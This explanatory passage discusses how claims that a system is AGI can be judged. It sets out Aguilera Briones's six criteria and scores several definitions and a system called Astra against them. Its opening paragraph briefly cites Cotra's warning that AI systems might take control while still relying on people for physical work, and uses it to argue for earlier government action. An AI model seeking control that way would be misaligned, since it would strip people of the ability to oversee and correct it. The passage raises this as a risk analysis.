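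Self-sufficiency is easy to picture, but nobody can run the full test. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do occasional jobs and it isn't clear whether the machines could manage without them. Companies could test parts of it, for instance by having AI run a chip factory for a year with nobody allowed inside. Governments shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before they act, because, as Cotra says, AI systems might take control while still relying on people for physical work.

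### Criteria for judging a claim

Some contracts and laws do depend on the label, so it helps to have a way of judging claims about it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes six criteria for judging whether a given definition of AGI could support a public verdict. He doesn't offer another definition himself.

- **Operationalizability:** Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result, including what would count as failing?
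- **Generality:** Does it require breadth across very different fields, which someone fixed before seeing how the system did?
- **Autonomy:** Does it state whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions? Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Reference standard:** Does it specify what the system has to match, such as which people at which tasks?
- **Procedural stability:** Does the same rule give comparable verdicts over time, without changes that reach back to results people already know?
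- **Governance:** Who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal, and who can change the rule?

Aguilera Briones gives a definition a low, partial or high score on each of the first five. For governance, he only records the answers, because a definition doesn't become false when its author profits from it. He calculates no total, so that a precise test can't make up for a conflict of interest.

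Huang's post can't be scored on the first five because it contains no definition. On the governance questions, the head of the company that sold the chips chose the standard, applied it and announced the result, and there was no means of appeal. Marcus's phrase "corporate fiat" describes the same problem. OpenAI's charter does better, scoring partially on all five. It compares AI with human workers but leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed and what it may cost.

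By the same criteria, the Marcus–Brundage list scores high on generality and stability, because it covers many fields and its authors fixed the tasks and the deadline in advance. It only partly meets three others. A jury would have to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber", only three tasks specify how much human involvement is allowed, and the standard ranges from ordinary film-goers to Nobel laureates. The list is strong on governance, because its two authors bet against each other and neither can quietly loosen or tighten the terms.

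Aguilera Briones also tested a claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. His verdict depended on what each kind of definition counts. The last column covers Astra.

| What the definition counts | Were the systems of 2024–2025 AGI? | Is Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on many tasks | Yes | Yes, on a longer list of tasks |
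| Economic substitution | Undetermined | Probably not, given its results on freelance and office work |
| Position on a scale of levels | No | Undetermined without a comparison with skilled adults across most mental work |
| Profile of mental abilities | No | No, while long-term memory depends on notes |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No | Closer than before, but ARC Prize says its result isn't proof |

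The definition that is easiest to satisfy scores worst on his criteria. It lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks and the people the model is compared with, so a company can always find a combination on which its model wins. The evidence on efficient learning changed the most in a year. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% in the 2025 competition on ARC's private puzzles, and Astra then learned ARC's newer games with fewer actions than people needed.

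He chose the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he says others still need to apply the criteria independently to see whether they get the same scores. The criteria also suit one purpose, reaching a public verdict that competing parties can accept. He notes that someone who wants a definition to trigger protective action should tolerate more false alarms. A court deciding who owns a valuable technology needs a precise test and a neutral judge. A health agency worried about AI-designed viruses would do better with a rougher threshold that it can apply early, because restricting a harmless model for a few months does far less harm than releasing a dangerous one.
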